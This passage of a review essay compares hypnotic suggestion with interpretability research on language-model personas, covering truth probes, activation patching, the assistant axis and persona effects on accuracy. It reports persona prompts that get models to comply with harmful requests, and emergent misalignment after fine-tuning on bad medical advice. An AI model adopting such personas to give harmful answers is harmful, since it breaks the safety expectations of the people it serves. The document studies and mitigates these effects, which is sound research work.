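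Phenomenological control, like imagery, could change activity in a colour region, so a scan can help to rule out faking but not demand characteristics. Dienes and Lush cite the scans of suggested colour by McGeown and colleagues and of fibromyalgia pain by Derbyshire and colleagues as evidence that suggestion changes the relevant brain activity. They also cite the 1994 skin conductance results, and they take such findings to show how thoroughly people can comply. In Scientific American's *Hypnosis Experts Cast Doubt on Famous Psychological Experiments*, Lush says that scans and skin conductance don't protect other psychologists from the problem, because suggestion can change both.

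A 1987 experiment by Spanos and colleagues suggests that responses to hypnotic suggestion closely follow a person's goals. Participants received a posthypnotic suggestion to cough whenever they heard the word "experiment". When people secretly working for the researchers stopped them on campus and used the word, they didn't cough. We would expect this result if the participants were acting, but equally if people produce a real urge to cough only where it serves a purpose.

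### Evidence from outside hypnosis

If phenomenological control contributes to a laboratory effect, people who respond more to suggestion should show a stronger effect. Lush and colleagues tested this in 2020 with experiences that psychologists usually explain in other ways. One was the pain or touch that some people feel when they see it happen to somebody else. Another was the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter brushes a person's hidden hand and a visible fake hand at the same time, and the fake hand may start to feel like the person's own.

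| Experience | People tested | Variation explained by hypnotizability |
|---|---|---|
| How often videos of others in pain caused pain | 404 | 7% |
| How intense that pain was | 404 | 8% |
| How often seeing a person touched caused a feeling of touch | 154 | 6% |
| How far the rubber hand felt like one's own | 353 | 9% |
| How far the felt position of the real hand shifted | 353 | 2% |

More hypnotizable people scored higher on every measure. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the correlations were "significant but modest" and that suggestibility left a lot unexplained. Lush and colleagues point out that single items on a hypnosis scale correlate about as weakly with a person's total score, even though each item is itself a suggestion. Modest correlations like these are therefore compatible with a large role for suggestion,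 though they don't establish one.

The rubber hand results have a more serious weakness. Lush and colleagues tried to change people's expectations by telling some of them that the illusion occurs when the brush strokes are out of time. Expectations did not clearly change, so the experiment could not test whether expectation causes the illusion. Their preregistered analysis was also inconclusive. Among the 124 people given no information about what to expect, average agreement that the rubber hand felt like their own, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.9 when the strokes were in time and −0.7 when they were not. More hypnotizable people agreed more in both conditions, but hypnotizability had no detectable relation to the size of the difference between them.

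That pattern fits a critic's view that matching sight and touch produces the illusion in everyone, while hypnotizability only makes people readier to agree with odd statements. Dienes and Lush argue instead that everyone expects the illusion to be stronger when the strokes match. The average expectations in that group were 0.7 for matching strokes and −0.6 for out-of-time strokes, close to what people later reported. On this account, people with little phenomenological control honestly express the difference as stronger or weaker disagreement, while those with more can truthfully agree. Both explanations fit the data. Lush also told Scientific American about a study in which people who only watched videos of the procedure gave the same pattern of answers. If so, the usual comparison with out-of-time strokes cannot rule out expectation, but this does not show that expectation is the cause.

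*How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* provides stronger evidence, from four studies totalling 2,042 people. The researchers measured phenomenological control with a scale that uses hypnosis-style suggestions but presents them as exercises in imagination. They studied two effects that seemed likely to depend on belief: hearing sounds while watching silent videos, and ASMR, a tingling in the scalp that some people get from videos of whispering or tapping. The other two effects were classic visual illusions, including the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

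Phenomenological control accounted for much of the first two effects but not for the visual illusions. This makes it less likely that high scorers say yes to everything, because they could have exaggerated the visual illusions too. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the setting in which people took the scale and for differences in measurement between the effects. The setting matters because people who take two tests together may try to answer consistently. Lush and colleagues had guarded against this for felt pain and touch by measuring hypnotizability in a separate session, but not for the rubber hand.

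In the fourth study, direct suggestions changed the imagined sounds and the tingling in people with high phenomenological control. This causal evidence, which the rubber hand experiment failed to provide, shows that such people can change these experiences to fit what an experimenter wants, but not how often they do so when nobody gives a suggestion. In *Phenomenological Control as Cold Control* (2022), Dienes, Lush and colleagues write that phenomenological control contributes "to an unknown degree" to the rubber hand illusion and to feeling other people's pain or touch. All these studies also rely mainly on what people report. The idea that the brain changes too is inferred from scans of people who received explicit suggestions.

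### What pretenders can still show

If Dienes and Lush are right, whether a response is compliant and whether it is real are separate questions. Differences between hypnotized people and simulators then suggest only that hypnotized people are not complying as simulators do, by knowingly acting a part. This somewhat weakens the report-only account, because a wish to please is no longer evidence for it. It does not support the special-means account, since Dienes and colleagues found no evidence that people gain new abilities when they are unaware of their own intentions.

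Phenomenological control could end up explaining any result. If brain activity changes, people complied by altering their experience, and if it doesn't, they complied by faking. The idea is testable only where it rules out some results. If an effect depends entirely on phenomenological control, it cannot be just as strong in people who have almost none, and the Müller-Lyer illusion shows that an effect can fail this test. The idea also implies that experiences should follow what participants believe the experimenter wants, even when the experimenter secretly predicts the opposite.

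Simulators can show that a response could be faked. If they fail to produce it, an experimenter still needs to know whether they guessed wrong, were only acting, or lack highly hypnotizable people's ability to change their experience. Asking highly hypnotizable people to pretend removes the last difference, but they may feel hypnotized anyway, as half of them did in a study by Franz and colleagues.

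## What language models represent as true while playing a persona

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model to speak as a particular character. A model prompted to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882 may state that an invisible aether carries light through space, although it would reject that claim without the prompt. The prompt may have changed the model's internal processing as well as its words, just as suggestion may have changed brain processing in the woman who reports colour in a grey pattern. Nobody knows whether a language model experiences anything, so the comparison with hypnosis covers only the model's output and the processing behind it.

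A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations. These depend on all the text so far, so any prompt changes them, even a request to answer briefly. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured one such change, without using personas, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They found the direction in which a model's activations differ between true and false answers, then added a passage of background text. This turned the direction in every layer, and turned it further when the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

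A persona always changes a model's processing, so a more useful question is whether it changes how the model represents the facts or only how the model uses them to produce an answer. A model playing Darwin would give the same answer about the aether in either case. It might still represent the claim that the aether exists as false and work out what Darwin would have said, or its activations for that claim might come to resemble its activations for true statements.

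### How a truth probe works

Researchers look for the difference with a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. To train one, they give the model hundreds of short statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and the same sentence with South Africa in place of Russia. They record one layer's activations at the last token of each statement, then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum, or score, is high for true statements and low for false ones. The Neurologic Pain Signature scores brain scans with the same kind of weighted sum.

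In the most common kind of truth probe, the score is the logarithm of the odds that a statement is true, so a score of 0 means a probability of 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. The probe's weights define a direction, called a truth direction, in the space of possible activations.

A common measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks falsehoods above truths.

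Scores from different prompts are hard to compare, because a change of format can raise or lower all of them at once. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a claim that scores 0 has a calibrated score of 0.4, a little closer to the false statements than to the true ones.

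### Fifteen historical personas

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They chose ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the persona would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. If a persona only made the model less strict about truth, the probe scores for both sets should shift equally.

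They induced the personas in four ways. The first was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge. The second was up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that didn't name the character. The third was fine-tuning, which changed the model's parameters by training it further on 300 answers in character. The fourth, a deeper form of character training, taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on self-descriptions in that voice.

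All three methods got Llama to answer in character, but not equally often. With the system prompt, it answered every question about its identity in character. It did so 98% of the time after fine-tuning and 50% of the time with 32 biographical examples. With the examples, the rate ranged from almost always for some famous people to never for some obscure ones. A second AI model rated how well Llama's views on open-ended questions fitted the character, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 59 with the system prompt, 87 after fine-tuning and 30 with the examples.

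For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. They then measured its scores for false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

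They also tested whether the models stood by false claims. They inserted a claim as the model's previous answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama, with the shift on the calibrated scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Training | Shift towards true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
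|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what Llama said far more than it changed the probe's scores. On the calibrated scale, the average score for false claims that the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. True claims that the persona would also have accepted averaged 0.86 after fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, the false claims scored well above the simple falsehoods that define zero. The probe may be responding to plausibility, since old scientific errors sound more plausible than a false statement about a city's location.

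The rows of the table are not directly comparable. The +0.12 for character training is the difference between claims the persona would have believed and those it would have rejected, while the other two figures are before-and-after shifts. It also comes from layer 30, whereas the figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the difference for character training was +0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model and +0.04 with the original probe. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute most of that discrepancy to calibration, because the original direction gave +0.39 after they reset the zero and one points of its scale. The difference is positive in all these measurements, but its size is uncertain.

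The defence rates have a similar problem. The 56% for emergent misalignment covers 13 kinds of claim, including ordinary facts such as the capital of France, for which the probe's scores barely changed (+0.01). The model defended false claims of every kind at high rates, so a change in what it represents as true does not explain the result. Simple stubbornness does not explain it either, since the model defended true statements only 35% of the time. For character training, the reward for staying in character could also explain the defence rate, because a model that plays Darwin well should defend Darwin's views.

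The result may also depend on the wording of the challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models with several kinds of pushback. How the models ranked when the pushback asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to how they ranked when it only questioned their answer. A single challenge is therefore weak evidence of how committed a model is.

Still, the two measures were weakly correlated among the fine-tuned personas (r = 0.21). Llama defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation persisted when Sturgeon and colleagues used the change in each claim's score instead of the score itself, so differences in the claims' initial plausibility cannot fully explain it.

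The amount of training does not seem to explain why emergent misalignment had a deeper effect. With 4,000 training examples each, a model trained to play Ada Lovelace shifted by −0.03 and a misaligned model by +0.18. Other training can also have lasting effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that kept a trained-in belief about themselves both with no system prompt and with an ordinary assistant prompt. In most of the models tested, those trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often. A persona prompt does not change the model's parameters, so its influence ends when the prompt is removed.

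### The protection gap and its units

The main result for the system prompt is what Sturgeon and colleagues call a protection gap, which is the change in score for claims the persona would have believed minus the change for matched claims it would have rejected. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.46 for 32 biographical examples, +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.56 for character training. With the system prompt, it was positive for all 15 personas.

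On a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.86 would be enormous, but these are raw scores in log-odds. A rise of 0.86 multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which would take a claim from a probability of 10% to 21%. The claims did not even rise. A breakdown for layer 30 gives the changes caused by the system prompt:

| Statements | Change in raw score |
|---|---|
| Simple facts true in any era | −2.38 |
| True, and the persona would agree | −1.61 |
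| False, and the persona would reject them | −1.88 |
| False, but the persona would have believed them | −0.91 |

The probe's truth scores fell for every kind of statement, and "protection" means only that they fell least for the persona's errors. Calibration makes this gap much smaller. With fine-tuning, the calibrated gap was about +0.08 at layer 30 and −0.03 in another analysis at layer 56. With the system prompt on Qwen 3 8B, it was +0.03 and was positive for only nine of the 15 personas.

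Some of the gap has little to do with the particular persona. On Llama, 32 facts about the right person gave a gap of +0.88 at layer 30. Facts about the other personas gave +0.67, about three-quarters as much, and encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects gave +0.33. The difference between right and wrong biographies was clearer on Qwen, where the right one gave +1.18 and the wrong ones gave −0.27.

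The results from layer 30 also deserve less weight than those from layer 56. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text but applied it to text in chat format. When they tested it in that format, its AUROC on Llama was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The breakdown in the table and the tests with other biographies both come from layer 30.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

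In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model a conversation in which it had already been playing a character, rather than a description of one. They then asked yes-or-no questions, filled in each possible answer as if the model had given it, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No".

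They summarized the scores as a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score for the factual answer − score for the other answer)

Suppose the probe gives the factual answer to a question a score of 2 and the wrong answer a score of −1. The question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2, and the probe now ranks the wrong answer as more factual.

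In Lampinen and colleagues' first test, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples of reversed answers followed. The margin for basic science questions became negative. But the probe could have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary use is also the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples and retrained the probe, so that it had to identify the factual answer whether or not the game was being played.

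The improved probe still reversed during longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, written for the experiment, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about its topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed positive for general science questions. The reversal appeared in nearly all the layers where the probe could read general facts reliably.

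The model's answers changed in the same way. The table gives the percentage of questions that it answered factually.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

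The chakras result is more convincing than the consciousness result because the claims about chakras were less ambiguous. Lampinen and colleagues counted a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer, which a philosopher might dispute.

The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it had not. A version of the consciousness conversation that Gemma did write had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticized its earlier answers, the margin moved much of the way back, but not all the way.

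Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a language model that becomes conscious changed it only somewhat. To reverse the probe, the model apparently has to be in the position of having made the unusual claims, since reading them was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing at that moment, and doubt that its underlying knowledge or beliefs have changed. The quick swings during the argument support that interpretation, since stored knowledge would be unlikely to change with each message.

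But the finding makes it harder to defend the simplest account of role-play, in which a model always keeps one fixed record of the facts and translates it into a character's words at the end. If that were so, the output of a probe measuring this record should not reverse. Either the record changes with the role, or the probe was measuring something else.

### What else a probe may track

True statements are usually more probable as text than false ones, and because models learn in training to give true answers, truth also correlates with obedience. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) compares prompt cues that imply an expected role or mental state to demand characteristics in psychology experiments. After a long conversation about chakras, "yes" is the expected answer, and a probe might respond to that expectation rather than to truth.

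One reply is that truth probes work on statements unlike those they were trained on. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who developed the kind of probe that Sturgeon and colleagues used, found that a probe trained on comparisons of numbers could recognize correct Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared such results with those of a classifier that used only the wording. In that test, the classifier's accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing, while the probe's was 0.97. But a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another reached an accuracy of only 0.07 to 0.55 on statements that one is smaller. Wording cannot explain the successes, but plausibility could, because a correct translation is also a more plausible sentence.

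Sturgeon and colleagues reply differently, using a second classifier trained to separate the falsehoods a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. It was 95% accurate, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. Llama's activations therefore carry information about what a person of that era would have believed, but the truth probe is not simply detecting that information. The researchers acknowledge that the probe could still be detecting plausibility in general.

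von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the objection directly by setting truth against its usual companions. In their test of obedience, the prompt demanded an answer in square brackets. The model's supplied answer to 7 + 6 was either 13 in round brackets, which is correct but disobedient, or 11 in square ones. On Llama, a probe trained in the style of Marks and Tegmark had an AUROC of 0.07, so it nearly always scored the obedient wrong answer as truer. Seven of the other eight probes they borrowed or adapted from earlier work also did worse than chance. The exception did well only because its scores tended to run backwards.

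They then trained a probe that could not rely on obedience or probability. They used simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols, plus questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. For those questions, the wrong answer was both the obedient one and by far the more probable one. The new probe passed the bracket test almost perfectly. It also passed a test in which the model played someone who privately believed that 7 × 6 is 13, so it was not tracking the character's opinion either.

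### Facts under a one-line persona

von Klinski and colleagues applied these probes to 15 personas who deny established facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The prompts were short, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They kept 1,486 questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants and wrongly in character. For the hardest test, they placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt gave no clue to which was true. The AUROCs were:

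| Probe trained on | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.626 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
| Facts, including orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The researchers trained the last probe without any persona examples, so they had not fitted it to the result. It still ranked the real facts above the persona's claims in all three models. The models had therefore kept information that separates fact from falsehood while their most likely answer was the false one. This supports the view that a short persona prompt mainly changes what a model does with the facts, although a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

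The table also gives reason for caution about earlier results. On Gemma 4, the second and third probes would have suggested that the persona made the model represent false statements as true, but a better probe still ranked true statements above false ones. The first row shows the type of probe that Sturgeon and colleagues used, though they took their main readings from a much later layer of Llama, where it worked better.

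The probes had the most trouble with fictional personas. For the wizard on Gemma 3, the best probe's AUROC fell to 0.693. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds have become entangled with facts about the real one. If so, a persona that comes with its own world may have a larger effect on what the model represents as true.

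### Why the results differ

Sturgeon and colleagues found small shifts and Lampinen and colleagues found reversals, but their experiments had little in common.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Both, and Gemma 4 31B |
| Source of the persona | Description, examples or training | Conversation in the role | One-line description |
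| Text scored | Claim in a user's message | Model's "Yes" or "No" | Model's one-sentence answer |
| Result | Small shift | Reversal on the topic | Facts still ranked as true |

The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because the facts also survived a persona prompt in Gemma 3 27B. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Size therefore matters, but Llama is larger than all of these models.

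Where the claim appears could matter more. A model can process a user's false statement without endorsing it, but a "Yes" in its own turn is something it has said in character. Sturgeon and colleagues report that scoring claims in the model's turn made little difference, but they give no figures. The results of von Klinski and colleagues also suggest that the claim's location matters little, since they scored the model's own answers and found no reversal with their best probe.

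The conversation is therefore the most likely cause, though probably not because of its length alone. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) finds that repeating an assertion moves a model's activations towards a limit that depends on the question. The stories were also long but had little effect. Unlike repeated assertions or stories, a conversation gives the model a history of its own statements to be consistent with. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates factual truth from faithfulness to information supplied in the prompt. After the chakras conversation, a false "yes" is faithful to everything the model has apparently said.

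The questions also differed. Gemma answered only 78% of the chakras questions correctly to begin with, while von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that a model got wrong as an ordinary assistant. Facts that a model has learned less well may be easier to reverse.

The probes may be responsible too. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on opposite-day examples, which resemble orders to answer wrongly, but nobody has run the bracket test on it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Two directions built with different prompt wordings had a similarity of only 0.37 (1 means identical), compared with 0.9995 for two built with the same wording and different items. Truth probes could be less sensitive to wording, but researchers often build them in a similar way. *Testing the Limits of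 Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is negated, so a reading from one layer can mislead.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models have a range of truth directions, from general ones to ones specific to a subject. If so, a general probe could reverse on claims about chakras while a more specific direction still separated true claims from false ones.

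### An experiment that would decide

No published study appears to have compared short persona prompts with long conversations using the same questions and probes. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest testing long conversations next. Such an experiment could use Gemma 3 27B and questions it reliably answers correctly, for example about astrology. One group of trials would begin with a one-line description of an astrologer, and a second with a long conversation in which the model had already spoken as one. A third would begin with a story containing the same claims, and a fourth with a conversation about something else, both as long as the astrologer conversation.

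The researchers would use the probes from both earlier studies to score every claim twice, once in a user's message and once as the model's answer. They would also train a new probe on general facts in each context, in case the conversation had rotated the truth direction so that the earlier probes no longer matched it.

If false claims scored as true only after the conversation in character, regardless of where they appeared and which probe was used, the conversation would have changed what the model represents as true. If the scores reversed only in the model's own answers, that would suggest that the probes track what the character is expected to say. If they reversed only on the older probe, the probe would be at fault, and the 2026 conversation, like the one-line persona, would be a case where the model plays a role without changing what it represents as true.

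## Interventions and performance tests on prompted personas

Neither a truth probe nor a brain scan can show whether what it detects affects the answer. With a language model, though, researchers can change the activations directly and see whether the answers change.

### Copying activations from one run to another

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, then copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, the copied activations carried the information that made the answers differ.

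*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) applied this method to small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B. A system prompt gave the model an identity, such as "good student" or "bad student", and the model answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The prompts for the student identities differed by only one word.

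On average, the model gave the correct answer only 0.27 percentage points less probability when prompted as a bad, dull, stupid or dumb student than as a good, intelligent, bright or sharp one. The difference was statistically reliable because there were so many questions. The model got 272 questions right as a good student but wrong as a bad one, and 245 right as a bad student but wrong as a good one, a net gain for the good student of 27 questions, or 0.2% of the test. Words for race and colour had no consistent effect.

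To trace the effect, Poonia and Jain took questions that the model answered correctly under one identity and wrongly under another, and copied activations from the correct run into the wrong one. Copying mattered most in layers 1 to 3 of the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately, and in layers 9 to 11 of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. Copying the first perceptron layer's output at the identity word alone worked almost as well as copying it for the whole prompt. The early layers affected the answer only through later ones, so the researchers concluded that the early layers process the identity word's meaning and the middle attention layers pass it on.

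This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide. But the first layer's output at the identity word is little more than the word itself, so copying it comes close to editing the prompt. The test also used only the 2% or so of questions on which changing a single word changed the answer, and the model was probably undecided on many of them. Poonia and Jain also found that activations from a neutral "helpful" identity improved the answers of an Asian or White student, and inferred that the student identities had introduced a bias. But they patched only questions that the neutral identity had answered correctly, which guaranteed some improvement. In the comparison with the White student, there were 300 such questions, and 246 on which the student was right and the neutral identity wrong.

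### The assistant axis

A one-word identity is a weak persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied fuller ones in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under every prompt. They then averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it had taken on the role, and separately over answers it gave as the ordinary assistant.

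The role averages differed most along one direction, which was similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators and consultants at the other. The ordinary assistant was close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for all the roles.

An axis found this way might reflect only writing style, since a bard and a consultant write differently. So Lu and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to their activations during writing. Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to adopt a role completely. When a user asked Qwen, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it normally named its developer. After steering, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical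 prose.

Steering towards the assistant had the opposite effect. Prompts that assign a persona likely to agree to harmful requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering. Steering made harmful answers significantly rarer, and the models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

The researchers also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when a model strays too far from the assistant:

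if position < limit: new activations = old activations + (limit − position) × axis

Position here means how far the activations lie towards the assistant end. If the limit is 5, a position of 3 rises to 5, while a position of 6 stays the same. Capping eight layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The team chose these settings after trying many on the same tests, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller.

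These results make it unlikely that a persona is only a change of wording at the last step. An internal state that forms before the model writes its answer affects the identity the model gives and the requests it complies with. The results are weaker evidence about ability, because the models took the performance tests as ordinary assistants. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the axis may not be universal.

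Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for smaller components of a persona in Gemma 3 4B using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, many of them with a recognizable meaning. When the model played a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, some features linked to the assistant stayed active. In the later layers, none of these features were active for characters in stories the model wrote. Amplifying certain early features during role-play made the assistant reappear and comment on how to play the part. This suggests the model builds a prompted persona on top of the assistant instead of replacing it, although the evidence comes from four personas and only a few assistant features.

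### Expert personas and accuracy

The counterpart of the Stroop task for a model is a test where each question has a single correct letter or number, so style doesn't affect the score. As with people, a higher score under a persona is more informative than a lower one, because a model can give a wrong answer while still representing the right one.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models expert personas on 27 tasks in reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge. The persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none when given an expert persona matched to each question, such as an expert in ancient history. Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many when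 given a very narrow expert persona.

Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or favourite colour, could also change accuracy, lowering a model's score by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The researchers counted only the most harmful detail for each task, so this figure exaggerates the typical effect. Still, if such details can change a score, a gain with an expert persona need not come from the expertise.

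Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the description puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. A simpler possibility is that any extra text lowers accuracy. In models trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, every persona improved scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise matched the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute these gains mostly to the longer prompt.

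Personality prompts gave similar results. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), two such prompts lowered accuracy on easy science questions in all three models tested, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. Training a personality into a model had much less effect, with 22 of 24 scores changing by less than 1.2 points. If the personality itself reduced ability, training should have reduced it too, unless it produced a weaker personality than the prompt did.

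In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthened or suppressed neurons linked to personality traits instead of using prompts. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personalities raised average scores for following instructions, by 11 to 15 points, and lowered average scores on a set of reasoning problems, by as much as 39.5 points. Because the ten included opposites, such as high and low extraversion, much of the effect probably comes from disturbing the network rather than from the traits themselves. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the effect comes from this disturbance.

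Essays and advice are a poorer test because a judge may reward the wording. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) concludes that expert prompts make answers seem more expert and better structured without broadly improving ability. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) finds that personas add expert depth, but also make models follow strict instructions less well and include more unsupported details.

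These findings all match the Stroop result poorly. Persona prompts change accuracy, so they affect more than style, but names, colours and mismatched experts can change it too. To attribute a change to the persona, researchers would have to compare it with an equally long request to answer carefully. Palfi and colleagues made the equivalent comparison in people and found that the request worked as well as the suggestion.

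### Personas that are meant to know less

A persona can also call for less ability than the model has. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), researchers told six models to answer reading questions as Norwegian fifth-graders. Real pupils got 68.7% right, but the models still got 95.6% to 98.5%. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) likewise reports that models struggle to "unknow" things their persona would not know.

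The closest counterpart to telling someone that words are meaningless is a character who does not understand a language. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes in which such a character overhears where something is hidden. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion then asks the character what they said. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place, which made it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

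net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

If 80% of replies mention the mirror or the warehouse and 5% mention the twin's object or place, net use is 75 points.

In 11 open models, net use averaged 66.7 points when the prompt listed only the languages the character knew, and 72.2 points for English speech that the prompt marked as inaudible. Most of the models correctly identified the boundary when asked about it out of character. Adding a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points, but six models still scored between 39 and 69. In one reply, the character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned a parking lot from the hidden message.

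The hidden information also affected choices. When characters in four of the models picked one of two places to search, changing that information changed how often they picked the first place by 49 to 63 percentage points. These characters resemble the people in Augustinova and Ferrand's experiments, who apparently still processed the meaning of words after a suggestion that the words were meaningless.

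Most commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of at most 1 point in the main tests, yet used nearly all the information their characters were allowed to have. They may still have understood the Spanish sentence and kept its content out of the reply. They could translate the hidden words when asked, and Zhang did not examine their activations to see whether the persona stopped them from understanding.

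This restraint could also be fragile. Gemma 4 31B never repeated unheard speech in one prompt format, but its net use of that speech reached 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information. If the persona had blocked the model from processing the speech, a new layout should not have restored that processing so easily.

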